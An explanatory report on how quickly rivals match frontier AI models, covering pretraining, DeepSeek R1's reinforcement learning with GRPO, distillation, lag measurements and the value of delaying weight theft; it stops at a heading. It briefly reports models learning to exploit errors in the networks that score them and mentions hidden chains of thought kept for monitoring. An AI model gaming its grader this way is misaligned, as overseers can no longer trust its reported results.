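# How quickly rivals can rebuild a frontier AI model: reasoning training, pretraining scale and the value of delaying weight theft

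## What a frontier model is made of and how rivals can obtain it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The American research organisation RAND uses nearly the same definition, a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones at the time of its development. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The finished model is stored as a computer file, so a thief who copies the file has the model.

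The value of protecting a model's weights depends partly on how long a rival would need to build an equally good model without stealing anything. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, about four months later. Whether other rivals could catch up as quickly depends on which parts of a frontier model they have to rebuild and what help they have.

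### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a learned number, and these numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. (Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a research centre at Georgetown University.) Many developers keep their weights private and offer access through an API, which lets customers' software send text to the model and receive text back. A model is called open-weight if anyone may download its weights.

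Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "she put the kettle on the", an untrained network rates "purple" about as likely as "stove". Training adjusts the weights to make "stove" more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to follow an argument. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers measure the run's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. The result, called the base model, continues text well but may respond to a question by writing more questions.

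Post-training is everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it tries problems and is rewarded when its answer passes a check. For example, the model might make sixteen attempts at 17 × 24. A small program compares each final answer with 408, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write those steps out. Some checks are harder. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasts verifying a simple sum with judging whether a model has moved an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking anything. The second task needs a highly capable grader.

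A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then interpreted each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

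Pretraining and post-training depend on each other. CNAS explains that a stronger base model makes more advanced post-training possible, so a developer who copies only the post-training still needs a strong base model. Developers can also feed what a model learns in post-training back into the next round of pretraining.

### The parts a rival needs

Toner divides an AI company's valuable property into its models and three inputs: algorithms, data and hardware. A finer division helps in judging how quickly rivals can rebuild a model.

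| Part | What it is | How a rival can get it without breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The network after pretraining | Its own pretraining run, or an open-weight base model |
| Training data | Trillions of words of text, expert-written examples, ratings of answers, AI-generated text | Collecting it, paying for it, or generating it with another model |
| Training code and know-how | Software, model designs, the order and settings of the training steps | Papers, open-source tools, hiring |
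| Reinforcement learning tasks | Problems together with the checks that score them | Building or buying them |
| Reasoning traces | Written-out chains of thought to imitate | Its own reasoning model, an open one, or a closed one that reveals them |
| Finished weights | The model after all training | Downloading them, if the developer has published them |
| Hardware | Chips to train the model and to run it | Buying or renting |

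Know-how is the hardest of these to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) sorts it by the stage at which a developer uses it (pretraining, post-training or running the finished model) and notes how much its form varies, from an insight that can be explained in a few sentences of conversation to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. Two of the properties the paper lists affect how quickly rivals can catch up. "Observability" is whether outsiders can infer an insight from a product's behaviour. The paper gives the concept of a reasoning model as an example that is easy to notice and reverse-engineer, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. "Shelf life" is how long an insight keeps its value before others find it or something better replaces it, which can be weeks or years.

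Latecomers also benefit because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, keeps rising. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who starts a year after the leader needs roughly a third of the leader's compute to reach the same level. This assumes the rival learns of the improvements, which not all developers publish.

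The finished weights contain little of what else is in the table. Banerjee judges in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stealing them reveals the model's architecture but not much else, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that weights can give away some of the innovations behind them. The same limit applies to published weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a model is, also calls for developers to release the code for processing data and for training, running and testing the model. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a release that does this and covers every stage of development, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model, so that an outsider can trace a chain of reasoning back to the text the model trained on. Few frontier developers release anything comparable.

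### Four routes to the same capability

A rival may invent the method independently. Ben Cottier's *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* calls this "multiple discovery" when two groups reach the same result on their own, and adds that they probably draw on the same earlier work. Fully independent cases are hard to find because news that something works is itself a large hint. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier studied the spread of models like GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but Cottier thinks they had not built such a model because they didn't realise how useful it would be. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another group would have found either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling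 laws behind it after about six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months.

Much more often, a rival rebuilds a model from ideas that someone else has published or leaked. Most of these ideas spread through papers and open-source code, and researchers take others with them when they change employers. Some are stolen. Toner recounts that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

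Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term originally meant shrinking a developer's own models, which companies still do, but here it also includes training on text sampled from someone else's model. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, only a way to query it, with permission or by deception. American companies reported in 2026 that Chinese developers were distilling from others' models on a large scale. Many American developers hide their models' chains of thought to make distillation harder. Distillation supplies training material that lets the student's developer speed up or skip parts of the work, but, as Toner points out, it cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

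The remaining route is to steal the weights. This gives a rival all of a model's capability at once, without the team, the months of research or the cost of training. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, and does not learn from the weights how to build the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weights, which are a capability ready for use, from stolen insights, which are part of the capacity to build frontier models.

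Developers mix these routes. A company can read a rival's paper, pretrain its own base model and then fine-tune it on text from a third company's product. The model's release date doesn't show how much each route contributed.

### Matching a capability and reproducing a model

A rival matches a frontier model when it reaches similar measured capability by any route. Reproducing the model is much narrower, because the rival must follow the same method to build the same kind of model. Cottier's definition of a replication requires an identical architecture, training from random starting weights, and scores within 2% of the original on the same tests. Even a model that met this definition would have different weights from the original.

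DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Cottier estimates that the computing for OPT-175B's final training run cost about $1.7 million, against $12 million for GPT-3, largely because of better chips, so the cost by then does not explain the delay. Computing budgets and scarce expertise slowed everyone down, but most of the capable developers were also not trying to copy GPT-3. They changed the method as they went and produced comparable or better models.

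In judging the value of theft, the relevant standard is usually whether a rival can match the model's abilities, since a rival who wants those abilities has little reason to care whether the recipe is the same. But a match on some tests may not extend to others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in mid-2026, compared open-weight and closed models on computer-hacking tasks. On short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a long simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The institute treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

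### The argument that delaying theft buys little

The claim under examination can be written as two premises and a conclusion.

1. Rivals match each new frontier model within months.
2. A stolen model is worth to a rival only the time it saves, that is, the time until the rival would have matched it anyway.
3. So postponing the theft of a model's weights buys little.

Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, frontier weights are not worth much at the margin. Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, is blunter and compares securing weights to past attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and copied music. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, rejects their conclusion but accepts something close to Banerjee's premise. In 2025, Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor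 in the main line of development, though DeepSeek was somewhat further back than some commentators thought.

The leader's lead time is the period in which it has a capability that the rival lacks. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and the rival would match it on its own in July. A theft in January saves the rival six months, a theft in April saves three, and a theft in August saves nothing. If security measures postpone the theft from January to April, this three-month theft delay preserves three months of lead time. Postponing the theft by two years would preserve only six months, because the rival would match the model in July anyway.

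Whether six months is "little" is a separate judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of open-weight models, and treats those months as time to warn people and prepare.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, and "months" may be true of some components and false of others. Cottier found that access to compute was the largest obstacle for developers of GPT-3-like models. Neither data nor algorithmic insights seriously held them back, and most of the insights were public. A quick match in reasoning training would then be weak evidence of how fast a rival can produce a much larger base model. Brundage makes a similar point about DeepSeek, arguing that GPT-4.5 certainly cost OpenAI far more than the few million dollars people quoted for R1, and would be much more capable once OpenAI applied reinforcement learning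 to it at scale.

It is also unclear how much of the catching up is independent. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the homegrown part of Chinese capability (domestic chips, talent and data) from the part that derives from the United States (distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training tasks and espionage). Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main cause of the fast following and warns against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, while CNAS gives distillation more importance. If leaks keep the lag short, the short lag is not evidence that leaks are harmless. If developers closed those channels, the lag might grow and stolen weights might become more valuable.

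The institute's figure of four to seven months is a backward lag, the time since a leading developer first had a model as good as the rival's best model today. The argument depends on the forward lag, the time a rival will still need to match the leader's best model today. The two are equal only if the pace stays steady. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. The institute cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

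Lags measured from release dates can also understate the time a thief would gain, because a developer has a model before the public does. Cottier estimates that DeepMind published its Gopher paper nine months later than it could have. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the real risk of theft lies in such internal models. Suppose a company uses a new model privately for five months, and a rival matches it four months after release. The public lag is four months, but a thief who took the weights on the first day would have gained nine months.

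## How long rivals took to match GPT-4, o1 and later models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, usually considered the first open-weight model to match it, more than sixteen months later. DeepSeek took about four months to release a rival to o1-preview, or ten weeks if DeepSeek's trial version counts.

| Leader's model | Rival's model | Days between |
|---|---|---|
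| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 497 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| o1 (full version), 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 |

DeepSeek ran R1-Lite-Preview, the trial version, on its website and did not release the weights. It said the model matched o1-preview on two sets of maths problems. Among other Chinese developers, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview later that November, and Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1.

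Reasoning looks much easier to match than GPT-4 in the table, but part of the contrast depends on how a match is measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the October 2025 edition, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122.1. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024, scores 125.5, so by this measure open-weight developers reached GPT-4's level in under fifteen months. GPT-4's score is uncertain, however. The original March 2023 version scores 126.0 in the May 2026 edition, with a range from 121.5 to 134.0. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, was only somewhat quicker than the open-weight developers. Its Claude 2, released in July 2023, fell short of GPT-4 with a score of 119.9, and Claude 3 Opus, which scores 126.8, came out almost a year after GPT-4.

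A different way of counting reverses the order, putting R1 130 days behind closed models and Llama 3.1 405B only 71. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score to the day the open model's weights became public, using scores from an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama's release. The two models have nearly equal scores in Epoch's October 2025 data, at 128.4 for GPT-4o and 128.1 for Llama. The best score rose slowly before then, by about six points between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It later rose about six points in only three months, between o1-preview (134.6) and the full o1 (140.6). Meta therefore took a long time to reach GPT-4's level but was close to the leaders when it did, because they had improved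 little in the meantime. DeepSeek reached o1-preview's level quickly, but by then OpenAI was selling a better model.

The two intervals also cover different amounts of work. Llama 3.1 405B needed its own very large pretraining run. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released 25 days earlier and would have wanted anyway. The 130 days measure how long it took to add reasoning when a strong base model was already in development.

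### How close R1 came to o1

In its report on R1, DeepSeek compared the model with the full o1 of December 2024, and the two were about level. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American maths contest for school students, against 79.2% for o1, and 97.3% against 96.4% on a set of 500 other maths problems. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, 71.5% against 75.7%, and slightly lower in competitive programming. DeepSeek took o1's results from OpenAI's publications because o1 was hard to access from China.

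Raschka's count of 130 days is less flattering to R1. It implies that R1 scored no higher on that index than the reasoning models OpenAI released on 12 September, which included o1-preview. If R1 had scored higher than o1-preview, the lag would have been measured from a later closed model and would have been shorter. If it had matched only the full o1, the lag would have been 46 days at most.

The clearest evidence against a full match comes from WeirdML, a benchmark run by Håvard Tveit Ihle. Language models have to solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing Python programs. The tasks are meant to require careful thought about the data and its peculiarities, so a standard recipe shouldn't be enough. A model gets five attempts per run, and the best result counts. Each task usually has five runs. The score averages the best results within each task, then across 19 tasks.

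*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* applied this test to all the major older models its authors could find. The earliest version of GPT-4 that could handle tasks of this length dates from June 2023. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match its score, more than a year later. By then, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were well ahead of GPT-4. o1-preview and the reasoning models released with it clearly outscored all of these models. R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months later but did not match the closed reasoning models on these tasks.

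Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched the advance that o1 made. OpenAI's o3 advanced the frontier again in April 2025. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 improved on the first version but still fell short of o1. Three other Chinese models, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, then roughly caught up with DeepSeek but did not surpass it. WeirdML calls any conclusion tentative because it rests on very few models.

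I think the two sets of results are consistent. Contest maths problems have short answers that a program can check, and DeepSeek trained R1 on problems of this kind. WeirdML problems are longer and odder, and developers are less likely to have trained on anything similar. Epoch's broader index gives a result in between, with the May 2025 version of R1 scoring 139.6, one point below o1. A rival can evidently match a new reasoning model on tasks that suit this kind of training long before it does so on others.

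### Backward and forward lag

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, points out that the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 are a backward lag when measured from January 2025 and a forward lag when measured from September 2024. The value of a theft in January 2025 depends on the forward lag from that month. If the best closed model was then the full o1, the updated R1 was a point short of it after four months, and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed both after six months. The Qwen3 model scores 145.8 in the May 2026 edition of Epoch's index, and the updated R1 scores 142.2. So the forward lag was between four and six months, a little more than the backward lag.

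But OpenAI already had a better model, o3. It had announced o3 and some of its scores on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but released it only in April 2025. On the May 2026 scores, o3 has 147.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of that on 1 December 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it on 27 January 2026. Someone who had stolen o3 on the day R1 came out would have been ten to twelve months ahead of open-weight developers, when the backward lag was about four months. This assumes that o3 was as good in January as when OpenAI released it in April, though it was probably weaker, and all these scores have wide margins of error. Even so, the forward lag could have been more than twice the backward lag.

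Forward lags are hard to use because they can't be known until someone catches up. Almost every published figure, including those below, is therefore a backward lag.

### Measurements up to late 2026

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the state of the art by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report a slightly larger gap in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaging four months and 8 points over the first five months of 2026.

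Their definition of catching up is lenient. They recalculated every model's score many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that is probably worse can pass this test. When they instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, for example, fails the stricter test against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

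The gap in points also suggests the longer figure. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so 8 points are about seven months of progress. For theft, where the rival wants a model that really is as good, I would use six or seven months rather than four.

*How far behind are open models?* finds even longer lags. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. Across roughly 110 data points, open models are 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not available for download.

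Some of the difference from Epoch's result comes from how the study defines a gap. If closed models first reach 20% on a test in March, 25% in June and 30% in September, and an open model jumps from 15% to 30% the next January, the open model is four months behind. The study records three gaps, of ten, seven and four months, because the open model closed all of them at once. A reader objected that Kimi K2.5 appeared in the data with a gap of ten months although it was clearly not ten months behind, and the authors confirmed that this way of counting was the reason. Their figure is the typical age of the gaps that a new open model closes, which is usually more than the model's own lag.

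The definition can't explain why private tests give almost twice the lag of public ones, since the authors treated both kinds of test alike. They suspect that open developers leave some benchmark questions in their training data, tune their models to the tests, or both. They also speculate that the lag on real work is probably longer than on private benchmarks, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more business customers to learn from.

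The private figure may be too high, for several reasons. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. The makers of ARC-AGI, another private test, have to send their questions to the closed developers' own servers. Either arrangement could raise closed models' scores. The study also depends on many judgements about whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the authors overruled it in several cases, always to include a data point.

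Other estimates of the lag are shorter. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it estimated that the model was 3 to 6 months behind the leading closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies Raschka's rule to another Artificial Analysis index and puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, 3.4 months behind. On Raschka's list, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November.

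*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that rules of this kind are biased because an open model's score nearly always falls between those of two closed models. Comparing it with the better of the two, as Raschka and yaroslavvb do, gives a lag that is too short, while comparing it with the worse one gives a lag that is too long. Fitting a smooth line to each group's scores avoids this bias but hides sudden jumps.

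Even for a single model, the measured lag depends on the date used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had been out for 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's API on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The API date is better for judging what a rival can build, since publishing the weights adds nothing to the developer's abilities.

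These studies disagree on whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. yaroslavvb finds nearly the reverse, with a peak of 9.8 months at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and a much shorter lag since. That result depends on a 2026 index full of hard tests, on which older models score very low, and yaroslavvb warns that their order there is unreliable. Epoch's change from three months to four is small. *On Kimi K3* adds that a preliminary, unofficial calculation of Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. I would conclude only that open models have stayed a few months behind on public tests for about two years, while the frontier moved quickly.

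A company's resources do not determine how quickly it catches up. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Hacking ability and Claude Mythos Preview

The lag varies widely between skills, which the general averages don't show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models trail by about seven months. The lag has shortened in computer hacking, the skill to which governments have paid most attention. AISI, the British institute, measured a lag of six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025, and its 2026 comparison put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and found it similar to Claude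 Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Claude Mythos Preview was harder to match. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it could find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them. Epoch AI reviewed about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. At their old pace, developers of open models would have needed around a year to match it.

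In July, rivals still looked far behind. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

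The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the comparison is with what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer gets. The Decoder suggests that the safeguards could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse here than on general tests, if Moonshot trained it on the answers of a model that refuses to help with hacking.

By the autumn, rivals had come closer to matching Mythos Preview, though accounts differ on how close. Five months after Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models of similar ability had arrived. They named GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits without human help. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for about $1,000 per exploit, before users had received the fixes.

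Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scores about as well on an index of many hacking tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That is around when Mythos Preview appeared if we count back from October, when Epoch published the analysis, but before it appeared if we count back from GLM-5.3's release, in mid-September at the latest. So GLM-5.3 can do the kind of thing that made Mythos Preview alarming, but it may do it less well.

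Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides a better test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. They performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest network. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview, and AISI uses it to represent the frontier of closed models that month, although Anthropic has a more capable model. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

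This is one of the few forward lags anyone has been able to measure. Open developers took about five months to match June's best closed models on these tests, counting to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The model may have been more capable before release, because Moonshot deliberately reduced its skill at writing exploits (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). However, three simulated networks are a small sample, and the result does not negate the wide gap in browser exploits that the institutes found in July.

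Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview's general ability may come from confusing two scales. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, which adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to a page of notes entitled *Epoch AI*, scores on this version can't be compared directly with Epoch's public ones. Anthropic's scores for Mythos Preview therefore don't show how many points or months it is ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the public index.

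### What release dates leave out

A developer may have a model long before releasing it, as DeepMind did with Gopher. OpenAI announced its o3 model 117 days before releasing it. Rivals have unreleased models too, so the gap between release dates can be longer or shorter than the time they took to catch up. DeepSeek, for example, had a working reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, two months before it released R1.

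The more serious problem is that developers hold back some models. Edwards and Emberson include only models with enough public benchmark results, and they say their figure is probably too low whenever closed developers have better models that they haven't published. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview from the general public.

A developer that tunes its models to public benchmarks will seem closer to the frontier than it is. The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that this tuning makes the gap look several months shorter. A low score can also be deliberate, as with Moonshot's trimming of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

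Finally, the lag between two finished models does not show which stage of training was responsible, though a few comparisons come close to isolating one. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind by yaroslavvb's count, and R1, which was built on V3 and released 25 days later, was 130 days behind by Raschka's. Reasoning training probably narrowed the gap, but by less than the more than five months these figures suggest. The two counts use different indexes, and on Epoch's October 2025 scores V3 (132.3) was already better than the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0), which would put V3 less than six months behind.

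Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of July's Kimi K3 with further post-training, and Maier reports that Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning, over hundreds of kinds of task. Between the two releases, the lag fell from 95 days to 64, even though closed developers were still improving their models. Moonshot gained that month without a new base model, but only because it already had Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models ever trained.

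## How DeepSeek built R1 and what it cost

DeepSeek knew roughly how OpenAI had made o1, but not the exact method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, credited o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. Scores on a maths contest rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. OpenAI also described the habits that emerged, such as correcting mistakes and abandoning approaches that weren't working, and printed o1-preview's chains of thought for several problems.

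OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the problems used in training, the model's size or how much compute it used. Customers could not read the chains of thought, but they saw a summary and, as *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) notes, a count of the hidden tokens. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the chains of thought included "competitive advantage", user experience and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable.

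So rivals knew that reinforcement learning worked, but not whether it was enough by itself. Researchers had also tried scoring each step of a solution, and searching through many partial solutions as chess and Go programs do. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports that DeepSeek tried both without success. Single steps were hard to define and check, and the model being trained learned to exploit errors in the model that scored them. The search had far too many possible continuations to explore, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide it. A simpler method worked, using an algorithm DeepSeek had published in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning.

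### The base model

DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the pretrained network behind its V3 chatbot. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the network has 671 billion weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. The network is a mixture of experts, which means that much of it is divided into small subnetworks and each token goes to only a few of these.

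The fullest account of what came next is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September with a long supplement. DeepSeek explains there that V3-Base's training text already contained many worked solutions to maths and programming problems. This helped because reinforcement learning can only select among attempts that the base model can produce.

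Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add such answers. The training text ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so it can't include anything written by o1.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and deliberately left out any advice to reflect or check its work.

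At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. A program scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and added an equally weighted reward for using the tags properly. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks in long training runs.

The supplement lists about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check whether a proof is right. Contest websites keep their test cases private, so for some 7,700 programming problems DeepSeek had one of its older models write programs that generated new ones. DeepSeek then kept only the tests that accepted correct solutions and caught wrong ones.

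### How GRPO turns scores into training

The algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It judges each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the model writes *G* answers and answer *i* receives the reward rᵢ, then its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, ignoring the reward for tags. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers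 are rare.

The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. It starts at 1. Raising it for a good answer increases the objective, but only up to 1 + ε. This limit, called clipping, prevents a few answers from changing the model too much at once. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek kept the penalty small, with β at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

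Guo and colleagues report that a low ε stops the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. In the later run that trained R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so clipping affected a good answer only once it had become eleven times as likely. The January paper had left out this value and the number of problems and answers per step.

GRPO mainly saved memory and tuning, and was not essential. The usual alternative, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. That is hard to predict when the model may reverse itself later in a long chain of thought. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on maths problems using a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

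A strong base model mattered more. If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Before reasoning training, V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, the school maths contest on which R1 later matched o1. If every attempt at a problem had a 15.6% chance of success, a group of 16 would contain at least one correct answer 93% of the time. With a weaker base model and a 1% chance, that would fall to 15%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real problems vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same argument and concludes that having a good, cheap and fast base model was most of the difficulty.

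### What R1-Zero learned

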